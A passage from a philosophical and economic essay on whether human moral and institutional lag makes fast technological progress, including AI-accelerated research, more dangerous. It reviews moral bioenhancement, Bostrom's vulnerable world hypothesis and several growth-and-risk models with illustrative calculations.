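Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement by biomedical means as the remedy. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines a moral enhancement as a change that can be expected to leave a person with morally better motives. Schools and parents already try to bring about such changes. Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs, genetic modification and devices that would do the same, chiefly by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

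No treatment for moral enhancement exists in a usable form. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the hormone oxytocin can make people more trusting, but that its good effects tend not to extend beyond a person's own group. They would combine any drug with moral reasoning about why race or sex does not matter. They also mention Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder that reduces impulsive violence. In their book they accepted that scientists may never discover a sufficiently precise moral enhancer.

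The treatment would need to change about half the voters to get a climate law passed, but to prevent someone from releasing a plague, it would need to reach the one person in millions who wants to. Because that person is also among the least likely to volunteer, Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that their later work retreats from this position. The retreat is understandable, but it leaves the treatment more useful for changing indifferent voters than for stopping people who want to commit murder.

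Persson and Savulescu speculate that technological progress became harmful on balance when it first gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Yet they do not want to halt science, because they need it to develop a treatment that improves people morally. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* quotes Fenton's objection that continuing the research adds to the knowledge that could destroy humanity, while stopping it removes the hoped-for rescue. Steering research towards moral enhancement, as Persson and Savulescu suggest, helps only if it produces the treatment before anyone develops the weapons.

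### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and he would not trade freedom for survival.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma about free will. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that causes them to choose well more often takes no freedom away. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment can fully determine a free choice either. They add that kind people already find cruelty psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks of them as less free.

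That seems right for someone who takes the drug voluntarily. It is less convincing when a state imposes the drug, because somebody else then decides what the person will want. Persson and Savulescu's *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) goes further than drugs and defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. They say it would leave people extensive freedom, and that the harm it prevented would justify the freedom they lost. Harris's preference for freedom over survival has a similar difficulty, since the people who would die in a catastrophe might not share it, and they would lose their freedom too.

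Michael Hauskeller (2017) argues that a world where people can do evil, and some do, may be better than one where nobody can. His example is Alex, the young thug in *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the state conditions to feel sick at the thought of violence. Alex is a poor model of what Persson and Savulescu want, because he feels no new concern for his victims. But his case does show that a government that wanted obedience might settle for a drug that causes nausea.

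More practically, Harris objects that many disasters happen without anyone intending harm. He borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of the global village idiot, whose mistake could do as much damage as another person's malice. Harris would rather improve people's intelligence, partly because better science can save lives without waiting for a pill that makes people more moral. Persson and Savulescu agree that stupidity and negligence are dangerous. They claim only that moral improvement is necessary, and see no reason why researchers should not pursue both.

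Carter and Gordon doubt that intellectual and moral improvement can be separated so neatly. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer hold a conversation or make everyday decisions. Derek has gained knowledge but not wisdom, which they count as both an intellectual and a moral good. If they are right, a treatment that truly improved people's minds would also improve their morals somewhat. But much dangerous research requires only the kind of cleverness Derek has.

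### Whether moral psychology is flexible

Some familiar facts are hard to explain if evolution fixed human morality as firmly as this argument suggests. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell point to costly laws that protect animals, spending on severely disabled people even in hard economic times, and human rights law, which protects people whatever group they belong to. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of people worldwide had helped a stranger. More ruthless neighbours would have outcompeted a prehistoric group that behaved this way, so natural selection cannot fully explain such behaviour.

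They propose instead that people develop a narrow, hostile morality when they grow up among signs of danger, such as scarcity, disease and threatening outsiders. They compare this to certain water fleas that grow armour only if the water contains chemical traces of a predator. In safer surroundings, moral concern can widen. The reasoning, as Fabiano (2020) explains in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress*, is that how easily a trait changes depends on how it works now, not on how it evolved.

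Persson and Savulescu accept much of this but say that Buchanan and Powell are describing official ideals, not conduct. An EU treaty requires "full regard" for animal welfare, yet the EU breeds and kills billions of animals for food. Only a few rich democracies have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Threats also cannot explain every limit on moral concern, since people neglect future generations, who threaten nobody, and favour their own children even when they are completely safe.

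Both sides could be right, since laws and ideals can improve a great deal while private motives improve slowly. But neither side has settled how fast morality changes, and premise 2 depends on that. Fabiano notes that the abolition of slavery, one of the great successes of moral persuasion, took a long time and met resistance to the point of war. A morality flexible enough to widen over two centuries could still fall far behind a technology that arrives in ten years.

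The speed of technology matters more if Buchanan and Powell are right that human motives can improve with time and good conditions, because a slower pace gives them longer to improve. If motives never change, slowing technology down only postpones the day when people get powers they can't handle.

Buchanan and Powell also call inclusive morality a luxury good: it flourishes only in favourable conditions and can shrink when they disappear. A technology that made people rich and secure would support it. A failed vaccine would weaken it by bringing disease, shortages and a foreign government to blame.

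### Who would administer the cure?

*Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, which Andersson wrote as a master's student at Gothenburg, Persson's university, argues that the case for moral enhancement is circular. If people are morally unfit, they are presumably also unfit to design a programme of moral improvement. Rules written before anyone is treated would reflect the moral defects of the people who wrote them. Treating people first, without rules, would be reckless. And if people were already good enough to run the programme well, they would not need it.

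Persson and Savulescu reply that people have some moral motivation, but too little. Someone who knows in a calm moment that she ought to fly less may also know that she will give in when the next cheap ticket appears. She could take the treatment in advance, just as someone who wants to save money arranges an automatic transfer on payday. A first small improvement would make the next one more likely. They admit they have no satisfactory solution to the remaining problem, and add that it applies equally to moral education, since imperfect adults run the schools.

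The comparison with schools is fair, but the calm-moment argument applies only to people who fail to live up to their own standards. In the discussion below his article, Andersson observes that a racist is probably acting on sincere moral judgements. Such a person has nothing to regret in a calm moment, and a drug that made him more motivated to do what he thought right might make him worse.

One reader in the same discussion suggested that the treatment could spread without a government programme. Patients, parents and banks would prefer enhanced doctors, teachers and traders, so ambitious people would take it to get those jobs. Another replied that employers might prefer loyalty instead, and voters might prefer patriotism. Neither trait would have helped the people abroad whom the vaccine killed, and a loyal official might even have released it sooner.

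### Moral lag and political lag

The argument so far has concerned *moral lag*, the failure of people's motives and judgement to keep up with their power. *Political lag* is the same failure in institutions. Persson and Savulescu argue from moral lag to political lag by way of the voters, but this step is weaker than it looks.

Institutions can restrain people whose motives have not improved. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues call this "institutional bypassing" in *Moral progress* (2021). Markets, for instance, get selfish people to cooperate with strangers all over the world. Murder has declined steeply in Europe since about 1450, and Buchanan and Powell attribute this largely to states getting better at keeping the peace, not to people becoming gentler. Even Persson and Savulescu mention the law and security measures when asked why pilots, doctors and chefs, who have hundreds of lives in their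 hands, so rarely kill anyone.

Their answer is that somebody has to create the institutions. A threat of punishment can make selfish people contribute to foreign aid, but selfish voters will not elect a government that threatens them with it. This is a good answer for laws that cost voters money and benefit someone else, but a poor one for laws that protect the voters themselves. Even a thoroughly selfish person has good reason to want a ban on a weapon that might kill her, or safety tests for a self-spreading vaccine that she will catch without consenting to it. Moral lag therefore leads to political lag mainly when the victims live elsewhere or later, or when voters don't realise that they could be the victims.

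Political lag can also exist without any moral lag. Suppose ten governments can each release the vaccine, and all ten care equally about everyone on Earth. The vaccine is too dangerous to use, but each government studies the evidence separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is then 65%, and millions would die even though every government meant well. Making the governments kinder would not change that chance. Requiring three of them to agree before anyone acts would reduce it to about 7%.

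Better motives might even intensify some disputes. Another reader of Andersson's article pointed out that India treats climate change as a question of colonial justice, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem. Two delegations that cared more about morality might find it harder to compromise. They would still need a procedure for acting together while they disagreed.

Evidence of moral lag is therefore not necessarily evidence of political lag, or vice versa. Establishing moral lag would require evidence of what people are willing to give up for strangers and future generations, and whether that is changing. How long a rule takes to be adopted is mainly evidence about political lag. Records of moral and legal change are relevant to both, but a law against cruelty may reflect better policing without any improvement in people's morals.

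### Whether "lag" assumes that morality has a direction

The claim that morality lags behind technology seems to assume that morality has a direction, and that someone knows what it is. Sauer and colleagues report that some cultural relativists deny this because they think each culture supplies its own standard and no standard applies to all cultures. Other critics accept that moral progress exists, but object that philosophers who start from agreed examples of it may simply be endorsing the present values of the West.

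Persson and Savulescu rely on a comparison rather than a measurement. They note that people can still learn about morality from the Buddha and from Plato's Socrates, while what their contemporaries thought about physics is hopelessly out of date. The contrast is striking but has more than one explanation. Perhaps the Buddha and Socrates got a good deal right, leaving less to discover. The comparison is also about moral ideas, whereas the argument depends on motives, and the fact that people still read a good book about morality is poor evidence of how they behave.

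They come closer to avoiding the problem when they define moral enhancement as a stronger motivation to do what one already thinks is just and beneficial. We can say that a person fails by her own standards without a theory of moral progress. The same approach works for much of the argument about technology. Almost nobody, in any culture, wants to cause an accidental epidemic that kills millions. If people's foresight, self-control and institutions are too weak to prevent outcomes that they themselves would reject, their power exceeds their maturity, whether or not morality is improving.

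The more modest version covers accidents, haste and races that every participant regrets. It gives no grounds for condemning a government that knows exactly what the vaccine may do abroad and, after calm reflection, releases it because it values its own citizens' lives far more than foreigners'. Anyone who calls that government immature has to defend the ethical claim that foreigners matter more than it thinks. Many people would defend that claim, but their argument would no longer be about speed.

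Doubt about which changes count as moral progress is also a reason to oppose compulsory moral enhancement. Buchanan and Powell observe that societies have often treated harmless things, such as interracial marriage and lending money at interest, as grave wrongs. If the state in such a society had perfected medical moral enhancement, it would have strengthened its citizens' resolve to stamp these things out. It might also have removed their wish to reconsider, locking in the mistake.

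## Mathematical models of speed and catastrophe

Even if Persson and Savulescu are right that people are unfit for the power they are acquiring, getting it sooner is not necessarily worse than getting it later. Premise 3 holds only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, not just earlier. Philosophers and economists have modeled this question, and they disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about haste.

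### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom believes humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

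His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and some of them would soon have had the same idea anyway. Once millions of people could destroy a city, a few would do it, perhaps out of hatred or just to see what happened.

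Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. A contract that kept the peace between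 humans and AI would not in itself change any of these features.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
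| 2b | Great numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

The self-spreading vaccine killed far too few people to meet Bostrom's threshold, but a deadlier one could. It would be Type 0 if all governments, deciding together, would still have released it, and Type 2a if each released it only because its rivals would. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a story about the first atomic bomb. The physicists who built it calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. If they had found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure, they would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the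 bomb first. They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 their successors predicted about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the yield.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. He lists four possible remedies: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, making policing much more effective, and establishing global governance. He expects little from the first two. The second is close to what Persson and Savulescu hope moral enhancement will achieve.

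Speed is not part of the hypothesis. If the urn contains a black ball, drawing more slowly only delays it. Speed matters if protection takes a fixed number of years to build. Suppose the black ball is the 700th draw, and the world needs fifty years to set up adequate policing and treaties. At ten inventions a year, the ball comes out in year 70, when the world is ready, but at a hundred a year it comes out in year 7, long before then. If the protection is itself an invention, say the 600th, it arrives before the black ball at either speed.

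### A thousand inventions, fast or slow

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*. *State risk* builds up each year a civilisation stays at its present level of technology, like the risk from stockpiled nuclear weapons. *Transition risk* comes from developing something new. Faster progress means fewer years of state risk on the way to any given level of technology, and it leaves transition risk unchanged unless haste makes each invention more dangerous.

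The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A civilisation is about to make a thousand inventions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Until it finishes them, it also faces a background risk of 0.2% a year from technology it already has. Hazards this small can be added together, and the chance of surviving a total hazard *H* is e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718.

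If the inventions take 100 years, they contribute 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.10, and the background contributes 100 × 0.002 = 0.20. The total is 0.30, which gives the civilisation about a 74% chance of survival. If the inventions take ten years, as in forecasts of a century's progress in a decade, they still contribute 0.10, but the background contributes only 0.02. The total falls to 0.12, and the chance of survival rises to about 89%.

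Now suppose that haste multiplies the risk per invention by *m*. The fast civilisation's total becomes 0.10*m* + 0.02, which reaches the slow civilisation's 0.30 when *m* is 2.8. Speed helps below that figure and hurts above it. In general, the threshold is

*m* = 1 + *b*(*T*slow − *T*fast) / *np*

where *b* is the background risk per year, *T*slow and *T*fast are the number of years taken at each pace, *n* is the number of inventions, and *p* is the risk per invention at the slow pace. The top of the fraction is the background risk that speed avoids, and the bottom is the risk from the inventions themselves.

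| Inputs | Survival, 100 years | Survival, 10 years, no haste effect | Threshold for *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 74% | 89% | 2.8 |
| Background risk of 1% a year | 33% | 82% | 10 |
| Background risk of 0.02% a year | 89% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Risk per invention of 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Risk per invention of 1 in 100,000 | 81% | 97% | 19 |

Going faster is worthwhile even if it means much less care when most of the danger comes from things that already exist, but if most of it comes from new inventions, a 20% rise in the risk of each one is enough to cancel the benefit. Speeding up further adds little. Finishing in one year instead of ten raises the original threshold only from 2.8 to 2.98, because the total background risk was only 0.20.

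The example also favours speed by assuming that the thousandth invention ends the background risk. The fast civilisation finishes ninety years before the slow one, and the calculation counts no background risk for it in those years. If that risk continues at 0.2% a year, both civilisations have accumulated 0.30 by year 100, so speed gains nothing and any extra risk from haste is a loss. Speed therefore helps only if the finished inventions reduce the background risk. If they halve it, the threshold is 1.9. If they double it, the fast civilisation accumulates 0.38 from the background alone and is worse off at year 100 even if its inventions added no other risk.

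### Whether progress leads somewhere safer

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They write the hazard rate as δ(*A*) and add up the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

total hazard = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress, so doubling the speed halves the hazard endured at each level of technology. If advanced technology eventually becomes safe fast enough, the total hazard is finite and acceleration reduces it. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping also leads to catastrophe in this model, because any hazard that never ends will eventually cause one. Even returning to the technology of 1924 would not prevent this if people then had to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again and again.

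A reader in an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected to an earlier version of the model. The reader expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That would be right if nearly all the danger came from new inventions, but weapons already in storage would stay dangerous for as long as people kept them.

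Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting safety is that rich people are willing to pay more for it. In their second model, a planner chooses *x*, the share of potential income that people consume. The rest is what they give up for safety, whether by paying for disease monitoring or by banning profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

δ = *k* *A*^α *x*^β

where *k* is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable to them. The planner therefore gives up a growing share of income, and the hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow rich.

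The curve falls fast enough for long-term survival only if the benefit of extra consumption fades quickly. Economists measure how quickly it fades with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that survival is possible under the planner's policy only if γ is above 1, and much of the evidence they cite suggests that it is.

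The simulated world starts in 1949 and now has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the values were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the percentages, like the thousand inventions, are not forecasts.

Their optimism also requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society could always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Without that assumption, a society could avoid catastrophe only if its consumption fell towards zero. Aschenbrenner had conceded in an earlier version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields diminishing returns. According to a *Summary* of his paper,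 the philosopher David Thorstad objected to that version because it made consumption the source of danger, whereas new technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 model makes technology the source, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers his objection.

The planner is harder to defend. A planner who weighs every risk correctly and acts at once has, by definition, no institutional lag, so the model leaves out the lag that premise 2 describes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen without such a planner. Suppose safety improves on a fixed timetable, dividing the hazard by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years, whatever technology does. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazards over all future time sum to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If an acceleration makes technology grow like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the sum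 is infinite and catastrophe is certain, because each invention now arrives when there is less protection, even though none has become more dangerous in itself.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI in which nobody works to reduce the risk of extinction. The hazard rate rises with consumption until it reaches a ceiling, so faster growth raises the annual risk sooner. Because the hazard rate then stays near that ceiling, extinction is eventually certain even without faster growth, but faster growth leaves people fewer years before it happens.

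### When haste makes inventions more dangerous

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress, *G*, to the hazard rate:

δ = *k* *A*^α *G*^ζ *x*^β

The new exponent, ζ (zeta), measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is exactly as risky as running them one after the other. If ζ is above 1, running them together is riskier. When nobody takes precautions in response, acceleration raises the total transition risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

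This exponent determines the haste multiplier in the thousand-invention example. Going ten times as fast multiplies the risk per invention by 10^(ζ−1), which equals 2.8 when ζ is about 1.45. At that value, taking a century is as dangerous as taking a decade, but a pace in between is safer than either. Spreading the inventions over about 35 years raises the chance of survival from 74% to 79%. If ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed doubles the risk of each invention, the safest course is to take about 71 years, and taking only ten cuts the chance of survival to 36%.

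Precautions can make greater speed tolerable. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values of β and γ from their simulation, that limit is 5, compared with 1 without precautions. Some precautions guard against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, costs little more with a hundred laboratories than with ten. But safety equipment that every laboratory needs must be bought for each one, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their equation exaggerates the savings.

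Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude, in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and that people have to outrun it. But the newsletter also quotes their explanation that the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation makes each experiment riskier, which means that a civilisation can grow too fast as well as too slowly.

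### How much risk growth is worth

Even when speed does not affect the chance of catastrophe, people still have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of progress. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might end humanity. After *T* years of using it, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*), where δ is now a fixed yearly risk. People should go on using the AI until

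*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is the growth people get for each unit of risk. As people become richer, a year of life is worth more to them, and at some point the growth no longer justifies the risk.

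Suppose the yearly risk is 1%, so that people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% and taken a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start at all, even when γ is 1. The answer therefore depends heavily on the risk figures, which Jones calls "completely made up".

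In Jones's second model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than greater wealth does. People face the risk once, when they switch the AI on. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because a lower death rate benefits people in the same way as a lower risk of extinction, by keeping them alive.

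The planner in Jones's models treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones notes that their view would justify more caution. His models also imply that poor people should accept bigger gambles than rich people, which is awkward when one country's experiment puts everyone at risk.

Jones asks whether to take the risk and when to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that he implicitly sets ζ at 1, so a given amount of progress carries the same danger however quickly it comes. His simple model has no background risk, which makes stopping perfectly safe, and people in it cannot use a delay to make the AI safer. An online extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for pauses, and after its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, a pause turned out to be best in some cases.

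### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that already exists. What people learn while they wait to adopt it is central to the model. The technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to the technology's power at that point.

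Nobody knows at first whether the technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes a disaster seem a little less likely. Let μ be the probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would appear if it is. As long as no disaster appears, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so μ is about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and about 3% after forty.

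In the simplest case, where both technologies are equally suited to an industry, the industry should adopt the new one when

*N* − *O* > μλη [ *O*/(ρ − *g*O) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*N) ]

*N* and *O* are what the industry would produce this year with the new and the old technology, and *g*N and *g*O are their growth rates. η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, *d* is the damage per unit of output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. The right side is the chance of being trapped by a disaster this year, multiplied by what the industry would then lose permanently, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

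Adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident. In the example, the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Only about 3% of industries should have switched after twenty years, and all of them after about forty. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost sixty years. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. When the damage is small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

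In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government that released the vaccine was in the same position, since most of the deaths were abroad. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until enough time has passed, but both remedies need an authority that can make people wait.

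The model has two limitations that matter for AI. It works only if the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate. The example's 4% discount rate is too low for Jones's 10% growth, let alone a century of progress in a decade. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains that the economist Joshua Gans doubts this. He thinks laboratories are unlikely to reveal harms such as misinformation before people use the AI. If he is right, delaying use also delays learning about these harms, and early use on a small scale may be safer, provided people can reverse it.

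A self-spreading vaccine is a poor candidate for that sort of trial, because nobody can recall it once it is released. Animal studies and tests on isolated volunteers would be safer, but they take time. AI might design a thousand vaccines in a week, but researchers would still have to wait two years to see side effects that take that long to appear.

### Slow responses and widening gaps

Critics of rapid progress often observe that new technology arrives faster than governments respond to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as an inequality:

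τ_AI < τ_response

The first term is the typical interval between consequential new AI capabilities reaching users, and the second is the time needed to assess a change and respond adequately. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this inequality does not prove that control is falling further behind. Existing restrictions may already cover the new capability, or a developer may hold it back until the safeguards are ready. The size of each change and the amount of protection each response adds also matter.

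The thousand inventions can show why. Suppose officials need two years to make each invention safe, and can work on as many as 20 a year. If ten inventions appear a year, a new one arrives about every five weeks, far more often than every two years, so the inequality holds. Yet the gap does not widen, since about 20 inventions await safeguards at any time and each waits two years.

At a hundred inventions a year, the officials fall behind, and by the end of the decade the average invention waits about 22 years. If an invention is dangerous for as long as it lacks safeguards, its risk has risen elevenfold, far above the threshold of 2.8. To bring the risk back down to the threshold, the officials would have to handle about 58 inventions a year, nearly three times as many as before. Premise 2 could therefore be true without premise 3, because in this example technology speeds up tenfold but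 institutions need to speed up only about threefold.

More officials would not solve every problem, because even if each invention still waits only two years for safeguards, about 200 will lack them at once instead of 20. Some dangers come from combinations, as when one firm sells a tool for editing viruses and another sells a machine that makes them cheaply. With ten times as many inventions awaiting safeguards, each can combine with about ten times as many others. If combinations account for more than a fifth of the risk per invention at the slow pace, a tenfold acceleration raises the total risk per invention to more than 2.8 times its earlier level.

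### The parameter that decides the dispute

Most of the disagreement about speed is over how much the risk per invention rises when inventions come faster. This increase is *m* in the worked example and depends on ζ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation. Testing time, queues, dangerous combinations and protection that arrives on a fixed timetable all raise it. Developing protective inventions first, as differential technology development aims to do, lowers it. The tolerable increase depends on the background risk and on whether progress reduces that risk.

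Researchers could estimate the number by comparing harm per invention in the same field at different speeds. They could count withdrawals per approved drug, infections per thousand laboratory procedures, or serious faults per software update. The worked example's threshold of 2.8 for a tenfold acceleration equals a 36% rise in risk for each doubling of speed. If doubling yearly drug approvals raised withdrawals per drug by 20%, and the pattern continued, a tenfold acceleration would multiply each drug's risk by about 1.8. That is below the threshold, so speed would still help. If withdrawals per drug rose by 40%, the factor would be about 3.1, which is above the threshold, and speed would do harm.

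Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show the effect of haste. At the slow pace, the thousand inventions have a 90% chance of causing none. If haste makes each invention 2.8 times as dangerous, the chance is still 76%, so the absence of a catastrophe would hardly distinguish the two cases. Researchers would have to rely on smaller accidents and near misses, and hope that haste affects these as it affects catastrophes.

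Researchers would also have to know why a field sped up. Engineers may work faster because their methods have become safer, which would make speed look harmless. A war or an epidemic increases both haste and danger, which would make speed look more dangerous than it is. The most useful evidence would come from changes of pace that had little to do with safety, such as a new legal deadline for approving drugs.

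Background risk must be estimated from separate evidence, including records of false alarms and close calls with nuclear weapons. The most useful estimate would be the risk remaining if all invention stopped tomorrow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's total risk at 0.1% a year to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. If the background risk in the worked example were 0.1% a year, the threshold would fall from 2.8 to 1.9.

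Evidence from modest accelerations could still be misleading about large ones. The officials who can handle 20 inventions a year would cope if the pace doubled from ten to 20. Anyone who studied that doubling would find no extra risk from haste and have no warning of the elevenfold rise at a hundred inventions a year.

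## Scenario studies of a century of technology in a decade

Mathematical models take the speed of invention as an input. Scenario studies try to explain what would cause that speed, which inventions would result and how people would use them. One of the most detailed is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), in which Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse defend their forecast of a century's technology in less than a decade.

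### Why research might speed up so much

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated that AI's was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, the computing power available for running AI systems rose about 2.5-fold, and more efficient software let each unit of computing power do about ten times as much work of the same quality.

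Their claim that AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than humanity's rests on these estimates. A 25-fold rise is a 2,400% increase, which is 600 times a 4% increase. The figure compares growth rates, not amounts of work, and it depends on how growth is measured. Human research effort doubles in about 18 years and AI's in about eleven weeks, so measured by doubling time, AI's growth is only about 80 times as fast. By either measure, AI's contribution would become dominant very suddenly. If AI did as much research as all humans this year, it would have done 4% as much last year and would do 25 times as much next year.

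These numbers date from March 2025, and some are based on informal estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps one.

Ten times as much research brings less than ten times as much progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working at the same time get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort must grow 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train AI stops growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI never enters a self-reinforcing loop of improving its own software, though they give such a loop roughly even odds. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

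Research also needs laboratories, and more thinking can't speed up a drug trial. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase. They expect AI to make up some of the lost time by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and planning the rest extremely well. They conclude that a century in a decade is more likely than not.

However, these studies measure progress as an average over all fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine did not advance.

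### The last hundred years in ten

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later a bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

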